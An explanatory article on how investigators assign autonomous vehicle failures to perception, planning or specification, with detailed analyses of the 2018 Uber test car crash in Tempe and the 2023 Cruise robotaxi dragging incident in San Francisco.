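# How autonomous vehicle investigations assign failures to perception, planning or specification

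## How a driverless car decides what to do, and who investigates when it fails

An autonomous vehicle, or driverless car, is a road vehicle that can drive without a person at the controls. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. When such a car hits someone or breaks a traffic rule, investigators try to establish which part of the system failed. It can be hard to tell whether the car was unable to do what its developers wanted or did what they had built it to do, and that was the wrong thing. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A car that fails to detect pedestrians in the rain needs better detection, but better detection won't help a car that follows a bad rule until someone changes the rule. The same question has lately come up for AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to pursue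 a task over many steps.

Only some of the automation on the road is driverless. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the automation levels defined by the engineering society SAE International. At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed, but a human driver must stay engaged in the driving throughout, and NHTSA classes this as driver assistance. An automated driving system (ADS) begins at Level 3, where the human must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the car needs no human ready to take over while it stays within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developers designed it to drive in.

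### One pedestrian, five stages

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h, 3.6 seconds away from a pedestrian who steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, describe the usual chain of modules, which would handle the pedestrian roughly as follows.

A driverless car first collects data from its sensors. Cameras record images, radar picks up reflected radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Satellite positioning and motion sensors track the car itself. At this stage, the software has not yet identified pedestrians or other objects in the data.

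Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects, with their type, position and speed. The next stage receives entries such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, at the right-hand kerb, moving left at walking pace". Neural networks pick out lanes, traffic lights and obstacles. Perception also works out where the car is, mostly by matching lidar points against a detailed map.

Prediction estimates what the pedestrian will do next. Its output might be two paths, one across the lane and one back to the kerb, with a probability for each. Tang and colleagues classify this step as part of planning, but other engineers treat it as a separate function.

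Planning sets the car's path and speed. It includes picking a route through the city, deciding on a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and computing exact speeds and steering angles that balance safety, efficiency and comfort. For the pedestrian, the planned trajectory is to stay in lane and brake to a stop. Much of the car's specification takes effect during planning. The specification is everything the developers require of the system, including its rules, priorities, thresholds and permitted conditions, and the cost weights that set trade-offs such as how much comfort to give up for a larger safety margin. Control, the last stage, converts the trajectory into steering and braking commands.

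Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe how a perception error can cause a prediction error, which causes a planning error and then dangerous behaviour by the whole vehicle. They add that momentary errors are often harmless, unlike persistent ones, as the robotaxi example shows. Ignoring processing delays, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 10 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If the detector misses a pedestrian 40 metres ahead for two seconds, the car travels 22 metres and can still stop in the remaining 18. After three seconds, fewer than 7 metres remain, and the car hits anyone still in the lane at about 24 km/h.

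A stage can also fail when its input is correct. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a test car turning right at a junction. Its perception module detected and tracked a pedestrian correctly, but the system did not predict that the person would cross, so the car did not slow down and the human driver took over.

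Perception is the easiest stage to judge, because investigators can compare its output with what was there. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that prediction and planning have no such ground truth. A prediction should cover all the likely futures, and omitting one is an error, but a pedestrian doing something improbable does not prove the prediction wrong. A plan can only be measured against the policy the car was meant to follow, so concluding that the planner failed requires a judgment about the specification.

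All of this assumes that the car's software has separate stages. In the end-to-end design that Tang and colleagues also describe, a single learned model maps sensor data directly to control commands. After a crash, investigators may have no object list or predicted path to look up, unless the developers had the model produce them as well. The specification is also harder to find. If engineers train a model on recordings of people who roll through stop signs, the car may do the same even though nobody wrote a rule that allows it. One could call that either a failure to learn the right rule or a wrong specification in the form of data.

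### Capability failures and specification failures

In a capability failure, the requirement was right but the system could not meet it. For example, developers require the car to stop for pedestrians, but on a wet night its detector does not register a man in dark clothes until it is too late to brake.

In a specification failure, the system did what its developers required, but a requirement was wrong, missing or in conflict with another. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a driving automation system whose maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, against traffic law. A better camera would not have prevented this, and the maker had to recall the system.

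The car industry has its own terms for these things, set out in two standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The older one, ISO 26262, deals with faults. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail". FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives nearly the same definition and credits it to the standard. Fu and colleagues give a flipped bit in a memory cell and a software deadlock as examples. According to Koopman and Widen, this approach assumes that a system will be safe if it carries out its design perfectly.

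That assumption fails for cars that have to interpret their surroundings. The second standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers systems that behave dangerously without having a fault. ISO attributes this to two kinds of insufficiency. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability", such as a sensor's limited range. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's examples of the second kind, a cruise control leaves the car too close to the one in front because its requirement for following distance is incomplete, and a system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the sign is not in its specification.

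Neither insufficiency has an effect until a specific condition of the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the inaccurate perception is the insufficiency. Under this scheme, glare or an odd-looking trailer never fully explains a crash, because the system must also have a weakness for it to activate.

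Capability failures include both the faults covered by ISO 26262 and the performance insufficiencies covered by ISO 21448, while specification failures correspond to ISO 21448's insufficiencies of specification. The boundaries are not always clear. ISO notes that functional insufficiencies, its term for both kinds of insufficiency, could be interpreted as systematic faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of sensor problems, places degraded hardware and crashed firmware under ISO 26262 and the scattering of light by airborne particles under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls between the two, and a sensor that drifts out of calibration with age can fall under either, depending on the safety analysis.

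The line between capability and specification can be just as hard to draw, and it matters more. A detector might pick up obstacles at 80 metres on a road where the car needs 120. If the developers had required 120, this is a capability failure. If they had required 80, the detector met its requirement, but the requirement was wrong. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list a detection range badly chosen for the ODD as an insufficiency of specification. The crash and the sensor logs would look the same either way, so an investigator needs the company's requirements documents to tell which it was.

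Developers also have less help in finding specification failures beforehand. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying specification insufficiencies. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", and that because the definitions of both insufficiencies depend on this term, defining it by its causes would be circular.

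Some specification failures never cause a crash. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work. According to Koopman and Widen, a car may immobilise itself to avoid a crash and so delay a fire engine. The car then meets one sensible requirement, to stop when it cannot handle a situation, but fails another, to keep out of the way.

### The test of cause

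To decide whether a part of the system caused the harm, investigators ask whether the harm would still have happened if that part had worked correctly. If not, the part is a cause. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Engineers can sometimes apply it by replaying the recorded incident in simulation with one element changed.

Several parts can meet the test at once. ISO gives the example of a car with a Level 2 highway assistant and a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. The assistant steers along a wrong path, the driver is not watching, and the camera fails to detect the inattention. Harm requires all three failures. If the assistant had steered properly, there would have been nothing to correct. An attentive driver would have corrected the steering, and a working camera would have let the system respond to the inattention in time. All three are therefore equally causes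 under the test. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness in one element that leads to danger only in combination with weaknesses in others.

A failure can also have causes of different kinds. Putze and colleagues imagine an automated car behind a truck that carries sheets of ice. The car's sensors observe the load imperfectly, which is a performance insufficiency, so the car does not adjust its distance. When the ice falls, the evasive manoeuvre that the developers specified for falling loads is inadequate, which is an insufficiency of specification. Either better sensing or a better manoeuvre might have prevented the harm, so an investigator who had to classify the failure under capability or specification would have to use both categories.

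The test can also fail to identify any cause. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the brakes are also broken, fixing only one of them would not prevent the collision, so neither counts as a cause on its own. Investigators then have to consider the two failures together.

In most crashes, then, the test yields several candidates. Which of them appears in the official finding depends a good deal on what the investigating body has to decide.

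### Who investigates, and what they can compel

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates significant highway crashes and every civil aviation accident in the United States. It determines the probable cause of a crash and issues safety recommendations, and it can subpoena records and witnesses. The probable cause is a formal statement of why the crash happened and does not decide legal liability. Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate as the board's chairman, stressed that the NTSB is not a regulator. When it recommended that NHTSA check whether makers of Level 2 systems confine them to suitable conditions, NHTSA replied that it had no current plans for a method of doing so. The board can also name contributing factors, and for the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, it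 named five alongside one probable cause. As of April 20, 2026, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed cases and two open ones, and both open cases involved cars of the robotaxi company Waymo.

NHTSA regulates vehicle safety and decides whether a vehicle has a safety defect. Its investigators usually start with a preliminary evaluation, based on complaints, crash reports and information they demand from the manufacturer. If they still suspect a defect, they move to an engineering analysis, with closer testing and more data. Either stage can end in a safety recall, in which the manufacturer gives formal notice of the defect and its remedy, which may be a software update. NHTSA can order a recall, but manufacturers usually start one without an order. If NHTSA doubts that a recall covered enough vehicles or that the remedy works, it opens a recall query.

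According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA treats as a defect any behaviour or design flaw it can link to a pattern of loss events. It can therefore act without deciding whether a system was incapable or wrongly specified. It also has few outside specifications to judge a planner against, because existing federal standards mainly concern conventional vehicles. That may change. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

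NHTSA learns of many crashes through its standing order on crash reporting, first issued in 2021. Under the third amendment, which took effect on June 16, 2025, a company must report a crash within five days if an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it and someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck, or an air bag deployed. The five-day deadline also applies to ADS crashes in which a vehicle is towed away. Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly, generally if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, though the threshold is lower if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

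Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the narrative. An outsider would probably need these items most to tell a capability failure from a specification failure. The number of reports also can't be taken as the number of crashes. NHTSA explains on its crash data page that several companies may report the same crash, sometimes with different values.

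The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants the permits that companies need to test or deploy driverless cars on the state's public roads, and it can suspend or revoke them without first establishing a technical cause. It also publishes the companies' reports of collisions and disengagements, which are switches from automated to human control during testing.

Companies also hire their own consultants, as the robotaxi operator Cruise did after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. Consultants cannot compel anyone to cooperate, but they may get logs and interviews that outsiders see late or never. The client sets the terms of that access and usually has a say in what the public reads.

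Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors whose main purpose, under section 61, is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from authorised automated vehicles. Establishing blame or liability is not part of that purpose. Section 63 lets inspectors require a person to hand over information or material, and forbid anyone to disturb evidence. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2023) list further powers over premises and road traffic, and offences of impeding an investigation. The published text of section 61 is marked "prospective", meaning that it was not yet in force. In December 2025 the government was still calling for evidence on incident investigation, in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*.

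## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she was the first person to die in a crash with an autonomous test vehicle. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental automated driving system (ADS). The car was driving itself along a mapped test route with a 45 mph limit, while an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

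Two NTSB documents contain enough of the car's data to follow the software's output almost step by step: the final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and the *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study from the same investigation. Investigators worked from Uber's logs and a playback of the sensor data that Uber prepared for them. They could check the car's movements against the Volvo's recorders, but the record of what the software perceived came only from Uber.

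### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg first appeared in the data 5.6 seconds before impact. She was in the left-turn lanes, and the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other, meaning unknown (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
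| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left through lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, which would have taken about 65 metres with moderate braking of 3 m/s². But because of how the system made predictions, it did not place her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

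The car's system predicted an object's path from the object's goal and its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already located it. The goal depended on the object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

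Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the tracking history, as if a new object had appeared. A single position doesn't show speed or direction, so the system went back to predicting that the object was static. If the label then held for a moment, the system built up a short new history, combined it with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle, and predicted travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. Herzberg was crossing towards the car's lane throughout, but whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions that showed this.

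The NTSB recorded this rule without giving Uber's reason for it. One plausible reason is that a change of class may be the first sign that the software has confused two neighbouring objects, in which case the old positions would belong to something else. Keeping the history might not have been enough anyway. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept the label "bicycle" and still predicted a path along the left lane.

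### Pedestrians outside crosswalks

Uber's software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. Without a goal, it could predict a mid-block crossing only from the person's observed speed and direction, and only while it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

The NTSB's final report gives two different explanations for why the system never classified Herzberg correctly. In the factual section, investigators wrote that she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. In the analysis, they wrote that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, and they attributed the missed classification to the difficulty of identifying objects at all. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving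 Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* went further than the first explanation, reporting that the car could not classify anything as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

The choice of explanation matters because a rule that withheld the pedestrian label based on location would be a specification failure, while a classifier that could not recognise a woman pushing a bicycle at night would be a capability failure. The analysis fits the rest of the evidence better. If the software could predict paths for pedestrians outside crosswalks, it must have been able to label them as pedestrians there.

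Uber knew that people crossed mid-block. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. The company had also used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for jaywalkers. By the time of the crash, its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### A second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted for the first time that her path would lie fully within the car's, and steering around her was no longer possible. From then on, Uber's emergency rules determined what the car did.

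Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a low limit makes the brakes come on gradually. When the system detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the hazard remained afterwards, the system braked up to the limits, but only if doing so would avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

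Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". The company told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the system would detect a hazard that did not exist and make a needless extreme manoeuvre. A car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. But when the hazard is real, a car at 43 mph travels 19 metres during the one-second wait. Any developer whose detector makes mistakes has to trade false alarms against late reactions to real hazards. Uber accepted slower reactions because it counted on the operator to deal with real hazards.

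A rough calculation shows how much the braking rules mattered. If a car brakes from speed *u* at a constant deceleration *a*, its speed *v* after a distance *d* satisfies *v*² = *u*² − 2*ad*. The Uber car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) 1.2 seconds before impact and 40.5 mph (18.1 m/s) 0.2 seconds before, because it was slowing for a planned right turn. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. These speeds imply that it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact at the earlier time and 3.6 metres at the later one.

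- If the car brakes at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, *v*² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3, or about 60, and it hits Herzberg at 7.8 m/s, which is 17 mph (28 km/h).
- If it brakes at 7 m/s² from 0.2 seconds before impact, *v*² = 18.1² − 2 × 7 × 3.6, or about 277, and it hits her at 16.6 m/s, which is 37 mph (60 km/h).

The calculation assumes that full braking starts instantly, with no delay for computing or for brake pressure to build. It also assumes that Herzberg is at the same spot when the car arrives, although in the first case she would have had about 0.4 seconds longer to walk clear. On those assumptions, the earlier braking would have cut the impact energy to about a fifth.

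Even without action suppression, Uber's system could not have reached a deceleration of 7 m/s² before impact. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, that would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the car had only 1.2. Braking for those 1.2 seconds under the jerk limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. The system would not have braked hard anyway, because it could not have avoided the collision within its deceleration and jerk limits. Removing action suppression alone would have warned the operator one second earlier and started the gradual slowdown sooner.

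Tempe police found that the car itself could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. At that rate it would have needed 20.7 metres to stop, slightly less than the distance available, but a delay of a tenth of a second would have used up the difference.

After the crash, Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph and had also changed other parts of the software, so the lack of an increase does not show that the delay from action suppression was unnecessary at 45 mph.

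### Which part failed

Some of the failures are easy to classify. The unstable labels were a capability failure in perception, since Uber wanted the system to recognise pedestrians and it did not recognise this one. The missing goal for people outside crosswalks affected prediction, but it was a specification failure because the software worked as designed and the design did not require a goal for them. The rule that unknown objects were assumed to be stationary was also a specification failure.

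The emergency rules belong to planning and specification. The planner followed them exactly, and the system reported no fault during the trip. Avoiding needless hard braking and avoiding hitting people were both reasonable requirements, but they conflicted, and Uber resolved the conflict by leaving many emergencies to the operator.

The loss of the tracking history is harder to assign to one category. When perception changed the object's label, prediction stopped using its earlier positions. A stable classifier would have prevented this, and a better rule for handling label changes would have limited the damage. An engineer could reasonably call the failure a perception problem, a prediction problem or a bad specification for how the two should work together.

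Even the missing provision for jaywalkers is a specification failure only if the system is defined as the software alone. If the system also includes the car and its operator, Uber did have a requirement for jaywalkers and had assigned it to the operator. On that view, the specification was complete and the operator failed to meet it. The weakness of this defence is that Uber had assigned the operator a task that people are known to do badly.

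The Volvo's own safety equipment doesn't belong to any of the stages. The XC90 came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the Volvo's brake module could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its equipment switched on, varying the pedestrian's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo's product, but in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

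Uber ran a simulation that fed the sensor data from the crash to its September 2018 software. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked early enough to prevent the collision. By then Uber had changed how the software predicted paths, used tracking history and handled emergencies, among other things. The result suggests that better software would have prevented the crash, but it can't show which changes were needed.

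### The operator and the company

The NTSB included none of these software failures in its official finding of cause. It determined that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed five contributing factors. Three concerned Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate means of countering automation complacency (people's tendency to stop paying close attention to a machine that rarely fails). The other two were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

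Some of the board's 19 findings concern the software. Investigators concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's known limitations, including the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. They also concluded that the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable and the deactivation of Volvo's equipment had each increased the risk of testing on public roads. They considered occasional failures inevitable in a system still under development, and thought the danger of those failures depended on the safeguards around the system.

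The evidence against the operator was strong. A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. Streaming service records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash.

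According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. The estimate accounted for a curve in the road, from which the car emerged 3.9 seconds before impact. It looks low, if anything, because investigators seem to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. A car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time, so braking could have begun about a second later than they allowed, if the brakes responded at once.

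The board traced all three of Uber's contributing factors to an inadequate safety culture. It used "safety culture" to mean the shared values, attitudes and competencies that shape how an organisation manages safety. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no background in safety management. IEEE Spectrum reported that Uber encouraged staff to follow company norms such as "We have a bias for action and accountability".

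About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The second operator sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber decided that a new tablet made the logging easy enough for the driver to do alone, and the change let it put more cars on the road. It also removed the only other person who might have seen Herzberg or reminded Vasquez to look up. The cameras in the cars could have made up for some of this, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though they found violations when they did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

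It is hard to judge whether the crash would have happened but for Uber's poor safety culture. That test is much easier to apply to the culture's effects, such as the missing second operator. But poor safety culture explains why several safeguards were absent at once, when any of them might have prevented the death. Identifying it as a cause also leads to a broader remedy than fixing the software. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish introducing a safety management system, which is a formal system for setting safety policy, assessing risks, checking that controls work and training staff.

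Arizona had placed few requirements on autonomous vehicle testing. The governor's 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary. The state's oversight committee met twice, IEEE Spectrum reported, and one of its representatives told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without substantially improving safety. The federal government had only voluntary guidance. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety self-assessments and then evaluate them, and that Arizona require companies to apply before testing.

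### Who should carry the blame

Critics have objected that the operator took the blame for choices that Uber's engineers and managers had made. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person with limited control over an automated system "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's earlier examples were the control-room operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. In both cases, much of the press coverage blamed human error, although poor displays and training, among other things, had made the errors more likely.

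Before the final report came out, Elish wrote that the same thing was happening in Tempe. Within days of the crash, the police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. Elish questioned whether the safety driver's job was reasonable, since research on aircraft automation had shown that people are bad at taking over suddenly after long periods of watching.

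The NTSB accepted that research, having already cited overreliance on automation in crashes of consumer cars with Level 2 systems, so Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, called its conclusion astonishing. In Green's view, investigators explained that anyone in Vasquez's position would tend to lose vigilance, then named her lapse as the probable cause and the company that had put her there as only a contributor. Uber had far more time and knowledge than she did to prevent the death. Green nevertheless considers Herzberg's own behaviour probably the major cause. Green explains the report's wording by suggesting that safety investigators tend to use "probable cause" for the last event that could have changed the outcome and "contributing factor" for earlier ones. This is conjecture, as the report does not define the terms.

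There is still a good case for the board's wording. Watching the road was the operator's main task, and Uber's approach to emergencies depended on it. She had a show playing on her phone, against company policy, which goes beyond the lapses expected of a bored but conscientious monitor. An alert person could have prevented the crash with time to spare. The investigation also documented the software's flaws in detail, whereas a moral crumple zone would have protected the technology. None of its six recommendations, which went to NHTSA, Arizona, Uber and the association of state motor vehicle administrators, concerned the operator's conduct alone. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added a statement describing the death as "a crash that was predictable and avoidable".

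Elish's idea fits what happened outside the investigation better. Parties to civil suits for damages cannot use the board's reports as evidence, but a finding with one probable cause and five contributing factors can still lead people to rank them. NHPR told its readers that the board had found the operator's failure to be the "main cause", but the board called it the "probable cause".

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The state charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Streetsblog NYC's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates criticised the narrow scope of the case. Her lawyers disputed the account of the phone, saying that Vasquez had been looking at a messaging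 program for Uber employees on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, NHPR reported, her lawyer argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually because Uber had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Because of the plea, no jury weighed her distraction against Uber's design choices.

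## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi had nobody on board, so investigators could not ask, as they could in Tempe, whether an operator had been watching the road. They had to explain the robotaxi's behaviour by its technology or by the choices of the people who designed and ran it.

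The fullest public account is a root cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) commissioned it and filed a redacted copy with the California Public Utilities Commission, along with the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on the company's dealings with officials. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who also works on defining safety for driverless cars, then analysed both reports independently.

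### From the crosswalk to the first stop

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a Nissan to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. The woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

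Exponent found that, until then, the robotaxi's perception system had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software was already predicting paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route. It did not consider that the Nissan might hit the woman, or where she might go if it did.

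The pedestrian stayed on the Nissan's hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, then landed face down in the robotaxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. By this time the software was tracking her only intermittently, but it detected that something occupied the space ahead and began to brake and steer right 0.25 seconds before contact. This slowed the car only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. The left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her.

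Exponent calculated that the system could have avoided hitting her if it had commanded braking by the time she landed, 0.78 seconds before contact. It commanded braking about half a second after that. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, accepts that a real system needs some time to react, but thinks that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced the harm. As with Uber's one-second delay, developers have to weigh faster braking against more false alarms.

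Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which left about 2.1 seconds in which a command to brake would have prevented contact.

Exponent's comparison with human drivers is open to a similar objection. It judged that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the woman too, because people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and the car needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds available. But counting the full stopping time overstates how early a driver had to brake, as it seems to have done in the NTSB's estimate for Tempe. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph, roughly 23 metres from where it would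 hit her. Braking to a stop would have taken about 4.5 metres, so a driver who reacted within about 2.4 seconds could have stopped in time. Many drivers would have been slower or would not have noticed the first collision, but the case that no reasonable driver could have stopped is weaker than Exponent's conclusion suggests.

### The side collision that was not one

After the impact, the robotaxi's collision detection system used the struck object's last tracked position to determine which part of the car had hit it. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the system classified the impact as a side collision.

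Cruise had programmed the car to choose its response based on what it had hit, where, and how severe the collision seemed. After a frontal collision with a person, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. The system wrongly classified this impact as a side collision, so it selected a less drastic response called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.

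The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the spot as an acceptable place to stop. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the car set off again to find a better place and reached 7.7 mph.

As the woman's body resisted the car's motion, the left rear wheel began to rotate at a different speed from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after it first hit her. Otherwise, according to Quinn Emanuel, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

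### The minimal risk condition

The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the safe state a driverless car should enter when it cannot keep driving normally. California's regulations define it as "a low-risk operating condition that an autonomous vehicle automatically resorts to" when its automated driving system (ADS) fails or when a human driver does not take over on request. Cruise also applied the idea to collisions.

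Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE International defines a "minimal risk condition" only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite its name, it need not be the least dangerous option available. Pulling out of traffic makes another car less likely to hit the robotaxi, but that was a minor concern while a woman was under the wheels. The robotaxi was already in the best state available to it when it first stopped.

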